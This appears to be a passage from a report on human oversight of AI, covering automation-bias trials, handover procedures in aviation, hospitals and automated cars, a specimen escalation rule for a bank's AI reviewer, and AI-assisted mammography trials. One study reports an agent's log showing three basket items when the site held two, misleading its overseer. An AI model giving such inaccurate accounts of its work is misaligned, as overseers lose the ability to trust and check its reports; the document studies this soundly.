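*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a signal for each case, since a general warning doesn't identify which recommendation to doubt. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. The display combined a general cue, ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, with a traffic light and numeric rating of how accurate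 each recommendation was likely to be. Each rating averaged the estimates of three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the cues together, so it does not show which one helped. The overall gain also does not show whether physicians rejected more wrong recommendations or accepted more right ones.

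The traffic light is a small version of joint oversight, because other AI systems checked the recommendation alongside the physician. It works only if those systems can detect the error. Planted errors may be easier for them to detect than natural ones, which several language models might all make. If all three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green, and the physician would have even less reason to look closely.

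### Records of an agent's steps

When an AI agent carries out a long task, its overseer can usually read a trace, a record of the agent's plan, actions and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces, each with 12 participants. The participants oversaw an agent that used a web browser to do errands and answer questions.

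In the first study, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once and could read every step the agent took, along with summaries and screenshots. They found the trace long and repetitive. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log showed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket on the website held only two. In another task, the agent had to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site. It often failed to scroll down to the appetizer section, although the heading was visible on the screen.

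The second study tested three shorter displays on people who had to judge whether a finished answer was correct. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, which they also liked least. They found the most with a display based on the task's specification, which was also their favourite. A display built around citations fell in between.

For the third study, the researchers designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy improved by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer was 0.85 of a standard deviation higher than before. An organisation that measured only speed and confidence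 would therefore have judged the interface a success. All three figures are rough because the study had only 12 participants.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can plan to check every recipe and then skip a section. When the display left out the process altogether, people felt lost. They needed to see enough of it to understand where an answer came from, and they needed a way to check the steps the answer depended on.

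### Why the results conflict

Showing the AI's verdict helped the physicians in the order trial but hindered the people who checked sentences for DeepMind. Much of this difference comes from how often the AI is wrong. In the following invented example, officers use either a verdict display, which makes them more likely to agree with the AI, or an evidence display, which makes them more likely to notice its mistakes.

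| Display | Officers are right when the AI is right | Officers are right when the AI is wrong | Overall, if the AI is right 90% of the time | Overall, if the AI is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 69% |
| Evidence only | 85% | 60% | 82.5% | 75% |

The two displays give the same overall accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time. Above that, the verdict display does better, even though officers who use it miss 70% of the AI's mistakes. If a trial used an accurate AI and reported only overall accuracy, it would therefore favour the verdict display, which makes people worse overseers. The bank can avoid this by reporting results separately for the cases the AI gets wrong, as Joint Activity Testing does.

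The AI's accuracy also has to be compared with people's unaided accuracy, which depends on how hard they find the task. GPT-5-mini correctly answered fewer than four in ten of the questions it was least confident about, but seeing its answers still helped people because they did even worse alone. The DeepMind raters were more accurate than their AI on the sentences it was unsure about, so following it was more likely to lower their accuracy.

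Whether people can verify an answer matters just as much. The students could check a label at a glance, so a warning was enough to make some of them look. A person without the training to solve a graduate-level physics question can't check the AI's answer by being more careful. The physicians in the last heart-sound block had conflicting evidence, and judging independently did not resolve the conflict. A warning can help people who aren't looking, and evidence can help people who lack information, but someone who can't interpret the evidence needs training or a more expert colleague.

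The base rate of errors matters too, because experiments contain far more errors than most real work. In the traffic-light trial, half of the recommendations contained planted errors. If a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, about 94% of its red lights in such a trial are justified. The bank's AI passed 9,415 offers, of which ten are bad, so only about one in 60 of the same light's red signals would be justified there.

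### What a display should make visible

For a loan officer who checks offers alongside an AI reviewer, these experiments support a display with the following features:

- *The evidence comes before the verdict.* On cases where the AI is unsure, the officer sees the relevant pages of the file and records her judgment before the AI's opinion appears. The DeepMind result supports showing evidence without a verdict, but the heart-sound trial is a reason to test the order before relying on it.
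- *Gaps are as visible as findings.* Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend helping people to review sources that the agent did not examine and information that it looked for and didn't find. The officer should see that the AI couldn't read page 6, or that it found no record of the employer.
- *Assumptions appear next to the requirements they affect.* If the bank requires a stable income and the AI has assumed that a seasonal contract will be renewed, the display states both together. A summary of the AI's general method would hide this assumption.
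- *The officer can check the result itself.* The pizza order went wrong because the participant read the log and not the basket. The officer should be able to open the actual offer that the bank will send, as well as the AI's description of it.
- *Error rates are recent and specific.* "This reviewer missed 12 of the last 40 forged payslips we tested" tells the officer where to look, while "96% accurate" does not. Regular updates would also reveal a decline that she might not notice or report herself.
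- *Other possibilities remain open.* If the AI lists possible problems, the officer should have to look for one that is not on the list, because people tend to stop at the options they see.

An officer with 15 seconds per offer could not use all of this. The bank could show her the full display only for uncertain offers and a sample of those the AI passed, and give her enough time to read it. The bank would then have to plant known errors among these offers to test whether the display helps her catch them, because she can become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate.

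## Handover procedures and the tests of them

Even with a good display, an officer who receives a doubtful loan file has less information about it at first than the AI reviewer that passed it on. Somebody has to be responsible for the file while she catches up, and it must be clear when that responsibility moves to her. Pilots, air traffic controllers and hospital doctors follow written procedures for handovers between humans. Rules for automated cars cover handovers from a machine, but that machine is driving the car rather than sharing the oversight.

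### Why taking over takes time

Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they took over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The picture they built up consisted more of predictions and decisions they would need later than of raw readings. For example, an operator who has just opened a cooling valve may expect the temperature to rise for another five minutes before it falls. A colleague who walks in at that moment sees only a rising temperature and may open the valve further.

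People who only watch an automatic system don't build up this picture, so if they have to act quickly, they act on very little information. They also tend to take over when something has gone wrong and the job takes more skill than usual.

Bainbridge's advice depends on how much time there is:

- If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine should stop it automatically.
- If the process can safely run for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and then shut it down.
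- If there is less time, a person may be able to gain some with a response practised so often that it needs little thought.
- If the process can fail within seconds and without warning, the machine must respond by itself. If engineers can't make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

A bank can delay a loan offer with little harm, so its AI reviewer should stop a doubtful offer first and ask the officer afterwards. Stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new system may be less safe, because neither system would have all the records.

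The evidence about early arrivals comes from observation of process plants, not from an experiment. A loan file does not keep changing as a plant does, but an officer who takes one over also lacks the results of the earlier work.

### Exchanging the flight controls

The shortest of these procedures transfers only control. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends it for any two pilots who share an aircraft. The pilot giving up control says, "You have the flight controls." The other replies, "I have the flight controls," and the first pilot repeats the original statement. The guidance also recommends a visual check that the other person has the controls.

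The receiver confirms the exchange, and if she says nothing, control stays where it was. A student returning the controls must keep flying until the instructor claims them. The pilots need no briefing because they have both been watching the same flight.

An instructor who has to prevent an accident takes the controls and calmly announces that she has them, without waiting for this exchange. So a pilot can take control without the other's agreement but needs the other's acceptance to hand it over. The same rule would suit joint oversight. A loan officer should be able to take any file from the AI reviewer at once, while the AI should remain responsible for holding an offer until she has accepted the case.

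The FAA introduced the guidance after many accidents in which pilots misunderstood who was flying, as also happened on Air France 447. The FAA calls the procedure proven but cites no trial of it.

### The controller's relief briefing

An air traffic controller who starts a shift has not been watching the traffic, so she needs information as well as control. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014) sets out four steps:

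1. *Preview.* The incoming controller works through a checklist and the written status information, watches the traffic and listens to the radio. She then says that she is ready for the briefing.
2. *Briefing.* The outgoing controller explains anything unusual, describes the traffic and says which aircraft he is in contact with. She asks questions until she understands the situation.
3. *Transfer.* She states that she has taken responsibility. He releases the position to her and notes the time.
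4. *Review.* He goes through the checklist and notes again, tells her about anything he left out, and watches to see whether she needs help.

Both controllers are equally responsible for a complete and accurate briefing. The incoming controller must settle any open questions before she accepts the position, and the outgoing controller remains in charge until she accepts it. Controllers speak only about what has just changed and put everything else in writing, because those who relied on memory often forgot things. Since 9 July 2026, the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026) has also explicitly required both controllers to refer to their facility's checklist during the briefing.

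The FAA, in *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities*, tells facilities to record relief briefings where practicable, which lets investigators check what the outgoing controller said. In *En Route Operational Errors*, Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008) analysed investigations of 1,965 cases from 2001 to 2004 in which a controller had let aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Investigators had named the relief briefing as a cause in 455 of them. Of these, 95 (21%) happened in the first ten minutes after the new controller took over, more than in any later ten-minute period.

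This doesn't prove that the first ten minutes are the most dangerous. Every turn at a position includes them, but many turns end before the sixtieth minute, so more errors would occur early even if the risk never changed. Errors of all kinds also followed a similar pattern, including those unrelated to the briefing.

Bailey and colleagues could find the reasons behind the failed briefings for only 37 errors. In the first ten minutes, the incoming controller's failure to use what she had been told made up 23% of the recorded reasons, and incomplete briefings made up 13%. These percentages correspond to nine cases and five, so the difference may be due to chance, but even a complete briefing evidently fails if the receiver doesn't use it.

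Bailey and colleagues suggest that an incoming controller who knows the area from many earlier shifts may rely on her own feel for it, without working out what the outgoing controller intended. He may, for example, have planned to turn a certain aircraft within the next ten minutes. A loan officer who has read hundreds of files from seasonal workers could make the same mistake. She recognises the type, starts checking the income, and overlooks that the AI escalated the file because of a doubtful signature.

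A complete recording cannot show whether the receiver was mentally ready. The outgoing controller could find out by watching her work, but outgoing controllers usually watch for less than 30 seconds.

### Handing over patients

I-PASS, a format for doctors who change shifts, tries to deal with this problem by making the receiver speak. Its letters stand for five parts:

- *Illness severity*: how sick the patient is.
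- *Patient summary*: what brought the patient in, and what has happened since.
- *Action list*: what the next doctor has to do, and by when.
- *Situation awareness and contingency plans*: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- *Synthesis by receiver*: the next doctor summarises the case in her own words and asks questions.

The receiver confirms the handover by summarizing it. There is no automatic fallback, so if the outgoing doctor hears no summary, he has to ask for one before he leaves.

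Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested I-PASS in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014). They compared 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada, before and after the hospitals introduced it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
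| Harm that nobody could have prevented, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes spent handing over each patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% across the nine hospitals and fell significantly at six of them. Handovers did not take significantly longer. The study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old procedures, so something else may have improved over the same period. However, unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that errors fell because the later patients were healthier.

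Along with the five-letter mnemonic, the hospitals introduced training for doctors, observation and feedback by senior staff, and a campaign to promote the programme. The study therefore supports the whole package and cannot show how much the receiver's summary contributed. It also tested handovers between two doctors who could question each other.

When a language model writes the handover note, the receiver may have nobody to question. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman and colleagues (2024) had clinicians rate AI and doctors' notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. On a five-point scale, the AI's notes scored 4.04 for usefulness and the doctors' notes 4.36. For patient safety, the scores were 4.06 and 4.50.

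*Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in the documents that hand a patient over to the doctors who provide care after a hospital stay. Reviewers rated the AI's summaries of 100 stays about as highly overall as the doctors'. The AI's summaries were more concise but less complete, and they contained an average of 2.9 errors each, compared with 1.8 in the doctors' summaries.

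Both studies judged the documents but did not track what the next doctor did with them. Omissions are probably the worst kind of error in a handover, because a reader can question a strange statement but has no reason to suspect that one is missing. A bank could reduce this danger by having ordinary software, rather than the language model, list the pages the AI reviewer did not read.

### When an automated car hands back control

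The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving systems that automatically keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). Such a system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system is on, it does all the driving, and the driver may use the car's screens for other things.

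The system issues a *transition demand* for the driver to take over. The cause may be a planned event, such as reaching a motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. The car must then switch off whatever the driver was watching on its screens and control the wipers, demisters and lights that she may need. It hands her control of the steering and speed, but she must work out most of what the traffic is doing by looking at the road.

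The driver confirms by taking control. If she doesn't respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which usually means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must give her at least ten seconds before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the car must respond by itself, whereas Uber relied on the operator to do so in Tempe.

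Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what the driver has to be able to do by then. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies. On average, drivers took about 2.7 seconds to start steering or braking. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

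Understanding the situation takes longer. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting one to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the final moment. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues measured how long drivers in a simulator took to steer steadily again.

| What people had to do | Time |
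|---|---|
| Start steering or braking | About 2.7 seconds on average |
| Place the surrounding cars correctly | Improved until about 7 to 12 seconds |
| Judge the speed of those cars | Still improving at 20 seconds |
| Steer steadily | About 35 to 40 seconds |

These studies used different people and methods, so the times don't describe the stages of a single takeover. Still, the results suggest that ten seconds is long enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but not always long enough to understand the traffic. An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and the car's fallback is most important for them.

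A loan officer may also open an escalated file within seconds, before she understands the case. The bank would be wrong to treat this as acceptance of the handover, just as it would be wrong to treat a driver's hand on the wheel as proof of awareness.

### Whether more automation makes takeovers worse

Bainbridge's argument implies that people should be worse at taking over when the machine has been doing more of the work. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for this pattern in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. With more automation, people had less work and did better while the machine functioned, but when it failed they did worse and knew less about the situation. These problems were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

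By this account, a bank takes a bigger risk when its AI starts proposing which offers to stop than when the AI starts calculating the risk of each loan. However, many of the experiments used simplified tasks and inexperienced participants.

Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the result in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They studied licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the expected trade-off, in which more automation helps in routine work but harms performance during failures. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the effect. The two groups disagree about whether the pattern applies to trained crews who know their plant well, so it would be unwise to assume either that professionals are unaffected or that every increase in automation harms them. A bank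 can test this by switching the AI off for some test files and comparing officers who have worked with different versions of it.

### Loss of skill

A handover also fails if the receiver no longer knows how to do the job. Bainbridge describes how experienced plant operators bring a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Experts who have spent a long time only watching the automatic controls may work like beginners. If they do, they also can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control.

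Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge warned that the first generation of automated plants relied on operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that their successors would never have had that practice. Referring difficult cases to a supervisor does not help if the supervisor is also out of practice.

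The most discussed recent evidence comes from four centres in Poland, where doctors began using an AI adviser that marks possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked only at examinations that doctors did without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

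Critics doubted that this was a loss of skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Three months is also a short time for highly experienced doctors to lose a skill, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI.

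Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have picked up a habit of waiting for its marks and still have been able to find adenomas when they tried. If so, a reminder to search the whole image might break the habit, whereas doctors who had lost the skill could regain it only through practice.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that is impractical. Training should teach general strategies, because unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. The systems that need human help least often may need the most investment in training. A bank could have each officer decide several complete files a week without the AI. This would keep officers in practice and give the bank a record of their unaided accuracy. A steady fall in an officer's accuracy would show that she is becoming less suitable for handling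 escalated cases.

### A specimen rule for escalating one case

The following rule is for a bank where an AI reviewer and a loan officer both check offers before they go out. Its time limit is a placeholder.

| Part | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The AI holds the offer and escalates it if the deferral rule gives the case to the officer, or if it could not find or read a required document. | *Partly tested.* Experiments on fact-checking found gains from giving people the cases an AI was unsure about. The condition about documents is inferred. |
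| Contents | A note gives the urgency, a summary, the checks done and not done, the open question, and what to do if the answer doesn't arrive. The AI's verdict stays hidden until the officer has recorded hers. | *Partly tested.* The headings adapt I-PASS, which doctors used with each other and as part of a larger programme. Results on hiding the verdict are mixed. |
| Time allowed | The officer has two hours to accept the case. A separate, longer limit applies to her decision. | *Inferred.* Driving studies show that people respond before they understand, but they can't supply a time for loan files. |
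| Confirmation | She accepts by writing in one sentence what she has to find out. Opening the file does not count. | *Partly tested.* The receiver's summary was part of the I-PASS programme, but the trial did not isolate its effect. |
| Safe default | If she doesn't accept in time, the offer stays on hold and the case goes to a named deputy. The AI never releases an offer because time has run out. | *Inferred* from the United Nations rule for cars and from Bainbridge's advice on processes that are cheap to stop. |
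| Return of control | The officer closes the case herself. If she asks the AI for another check, she remains responsible and decides what to do with the result. | *Inferred* from the exchange of flight controls. |

Suppose the AI reviewer escalates an $18,000 offer to someone who works on a fishing boat. Its note might contain the following:

- *Urgency*: the applicant expects an answer by noon on Thursday, and the offer is on hold.
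- *Summary*: she works from March to October and states an income of $41,000.
- *Done and not done*: last season's bank statements match that income. Page 4 of her contract was unreadable, so the AI has not checked whether the contract covers next season.
- *Open question*: does she have work next season?
- *Contingency*: if the employer has not answered by Wednesday evening, ask her for a new copy of the contract and tell her that the decision will be late.

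The officer accepts the handover by writing, "I need to find out whether the contract covers next season." If she had written that she needed to compare the income with the bank statements, she would have repeated a finished check and left the open question unanswered. Software could compare her sentence with the open question and alert her to a mismatch, although this would also need testing.

Holding an offer is a good default only where delay does little harm. Cases the officer has no time for should wait or go to a colleague, as in the welfare office.

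The rule also needs a way to stop cases from passing repeatedly between the human and the AI. *Human–AI Handovers* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, proposes different thresholds for handing authority over and for taking it back. For example, if more than 10% of a day's payslips are unreadable, the bank might send all offers that depend on payslips to the officer, and return them to the AI only when the share falls below 5%. With a single threshold of 10%, responsibility would change every day if the share alternated between 9% and 11%. The preprint also proposes a time limit after which a human must review the arrangement, and a log of each transfer and its reason. It offers these as ideas for researchers to test.

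The bank can test some of the inferred parts separately, which the I-PASS trial could not do. For a few months, it could require the written sentence for a randomly chosen half of the escalated cases and let the officer accept the others with a click. If she settles the AI's open question equally often in both halves, the sentence adds work without helping, and the bank can drop it.

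## Trials in cancer screening

Breast-screening programmes have tested several ways of dividing work between humans and AI on hundreds of thousands of real cases. They suit such tests because many already use double reading, in which two people read each mammogram, so researchers can give an AI part of the pair's work and compare the results with those of two humans. The programmes also eventually learn who had cancer, because recalled women have further tests and cancer registries record women who are diagnosed after an all-clear.

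An *interval cancer* is one that appears after an all-clear and before the next screening. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* points out that some of these tumours had left no sign on the earlier images, so interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses. Pairs of human readers are also an imperfect benchmark. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* studied a programme with two independent readers and found that, for 23% of the cancers that screening detected, one of the two had judged the images clear.

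### Sorting scans by risk

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The AI both sorted the scans and advised the radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the workflow:

1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads the examinations that score 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that score 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.
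3. The radiologists see the score from the start. At scores of 8 and above, the AI also marks suspicious areas, but the marks stay hidden until the radiologist has read the images and turns them on.
4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her, or refers a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
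| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cases referred to a meeting | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers. The last row comes from the trial's final results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as the researchers had set out to do. It doesn't show that the AI reduced interval cancers, since the difference could be due to chance.

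Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this may overstate the benefit to women. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably have surfaced at a later screening or never made the woman ill. Earlier detection may help a woman whose cancer would have surfaced later, but finding a cancer that would never have made her ill leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours, and that the AI group had no more of the least aggressive kind of early growth. This makes it less likely that most of the additional cancers would never have caused illness, but it doesn't rule it out.

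MASAI's designers showed the risk score early so that radiologists would know how common cancer was among similar scans. They wanted radiologists to dismiss harmless spots more readily at low scores and search harder at high ones. This is the opposite of hiding the AI's opinion until the human has judged. The trial tested the sorting, the scores and the marks as one package and had no group that read without seeing the score, so it can't show whether the early score helped.

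The radiologists used their own judgement alongside the AI's scores. They were told to recall women with scores in roughly the highest 1% unless the finding was obviously harmless, but they recalled only 38.9% of this group.

### Replacing one of the two readers

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' judgments. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it, with access to the AI's score and marks, and decided whether to recall the woman.

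Because all three had judged every case, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have achieved.

| First readers | Examinations sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

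With the AI in place of one radiologist, 21% more examinations would have gone to discussion, but slightly fewer women would have been recalled and about as many cancers found. For every 100,000 women, the hospital would need 100,000 fewer readings and 1,562 more discussions. Even if a discussion took five times as long as a reading, this would save a lot of time.

The study can't show how many cancers each combination missed, because only women whom the discussion panel recalled had further tests. Any later interval cancer would count as a miss by the whole arrangement of three readers. Lunit, which makes the AI, reimbursed the hospital's costs.

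*Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, a cohort study of an Australian programme, found that the same division of work, with AI replacing one radiologist, would save 41.4% of readings and lower the number of recalls, but would find slightly fewer cancers.

Adding the AI to two radiologists does not reduce the number of first readings. It finds the most cancers, but in Stockholm it also led to nearly 50% more discussions. ReachMD's *AI as a Third Reader in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a similar result from Germany, where a third reading by AI raised detection from 0.68% to 0.75% of women but also increased discussions and recalls.

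### Marking normal scans and questioning all-clears

In PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, the AI also responded to the radiologist's own decision. This makes it the closest of these arrangements to joint oversight. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe two functions:

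- *Normal tag*: the AI tags more than half of the examinations as normal, and the radiologist sees the tag in her worklist before she opens the images.
- *Safety net*: for the most suspicious 1.5%, the AI shows nothing while the radiologist reads. If she passes the examination, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and she can change her decision or reject the alert.

Two radiologists still read every examination, so the arrangement saved no readings. Each radiologist chose, case by case, whether to use the AI software, and saw the AI's output only when using it. The AI group consisted of cases in which at least one radiologist used the software.

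After statistical adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the other group. They recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3) and sent about the same share to a consensus conference (11%).

The adjustment matters a great deal, because the two detection rates were closer before it, at 6.4 and 6.0. It was needed because some radiologists used the AI software to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases. This left the comparison group with more than its share of likely cancers. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways and got similar results each time, but a randomised trial would have avoided this problem. Some of the researchers also work for Vara, which makes the AI.

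The AI's safety net alerted radiologists to a possible cancer after an all-clear 2,233 times, and they changed their decision 1,077 times (48%). These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that the radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the published counts don't show whether the other reader had flagged any of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

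The normal tag raises the opposite concern, that radiologists will look less carefully at scans the AI has cleared. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert, but the tagged ones may have been easier. Comparing tagged scans between the two groups is more informative, because the AI also tagged scans in the other group, where no one saw the result.

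| Examinations the AI considered normal | AI group (at least one reader could see the tag) | Comparison group (tag hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

The lower detection rate with a visible tag is consistent with complacency. But radiologists in the AI group sent just as many of these examinations to a conference, which suggests that they were still looking. The counts are small, and the women and radiologists differed between the two groups, so this is only a reason to run a proper test.

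### Letting a rule choose who decides

In all the arrangements above that a hospital used, at least one radiologist looked at every scan. CoDoC, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, instead uses a deferral rule to decide which cases go to a clinician. It learns from past cases with a known AI score, clinician's opinion and true diagnosis, and identifies the scores at which the clinician has been more reliable than the AI. New cases with those scores go to the clinician, and the AI's verdict stands for the rest.

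CoDoC's developers tested it on past data, including mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues cite a similar test by Leibig and others, in which an AI decided the cases it was confident about and referred the rest to radiologists. This combination did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone. Such tests reuse clinicians' past opinions, so they can't show how clinicians would do on the harder mix of cases that a referral rule may send them.

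PRAIM includes a related calculation based on more recent readings. If nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal, there would have been 56.7% fewer readings, 19.4% fewer consensus conferences and 15.0% fewer recalls than with ordinary double reading. The 20 cancers that radiologists found in these examinations in the AI group would have been missed, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher. This calculation also assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining scans exactly as they did.

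### Arbitration when only the AI is right

In Stockholm any two available radiologists settled disagreements, while the German consensus conferences included both original readers and a senior radiologist. How disagreements are settled matters because when the AI detects a cancer that the human reader misses, the detection helps only if the arbitrators accept it.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of how panels in the Stockholm discussions treated flags from different readers. The figures below come from Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

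| Who flagged the examination | Share the panel recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Two radiologists, without the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% |

Out of 1,000 examinations that only the AI had flagged, the panels would recall 46 women and find about ten cancers. Out of 1,000 that only one radiologist had flagged, they would recall 142 women and find about five. The panels trusted the AI's flags less, although they found more cancers among the examinations it had flagged.

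This doesn't prove that the panels dismissed too many of the AI's flags, which may have been a mixture of clear cancers and obviously harmless spots that the panels sorted well. Only follow-up of the women the panels did not recall can settle this. The panels also knew that two radiologists had cleared every scan flagged by the AI alone, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss those flags. If the AI had actually replaced one radiologist, only one would have cleared the scan, and the panel might have taken the flag more seriously.

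Karin Dembrower says in *10 gånger fler cancerfall hittas när AI har flaggat en mammografiundersökning*, a text on the Capio S:t Göran hospital's own website, that radiologists tend to agree with each other and see the same things. If so, a second radiologist's flag adds less information than it seems to.

In the London study of an AI second reader, the AI correctly flagged 93 women for recall whom the arbitrating pair did not recall. Of these women, 28 developed an interval cancer and 52 had a cancer found at the next screening round. Warren and colleagues also report that in 24 cases the AI's only marks were in the right place, so misplaced marks do not explain every dismissal. Some of these tumours may still have been too faint for any human to confirm at the time.

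Arbitrators dismiss correct flags from human readers too. In the programme with two independent readers, women whose flags the panel had discussed and dismissed were more likely to have cancer later than women whom both readers had cleared. A programme could therefore keep a list of dismissed flags, whoever raised them, and re-examine those women sooner. It could also conceal who raised each flag, although second readers in the Strasbourg simulation did better when they knew the source.

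### Errors that arbitration can't correct

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) has a more basic limit, because its retina specialists never saw the AI's output. The AI and three specialists each judged 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye separately. The researchers then simulated double reading by the AI and one specialist, with a second specialist deciding whenever they disagreed.

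The simulation cut the number of human readings from just over two per photograph to just over one. The table shows how often it corrected the AI's mistakes for each pair of specialists.

| Disease | AI false alarms corrected | AI misses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 64–94% of 358 | 3–30% of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 90–97% of 72 | 46–54% of 37 |
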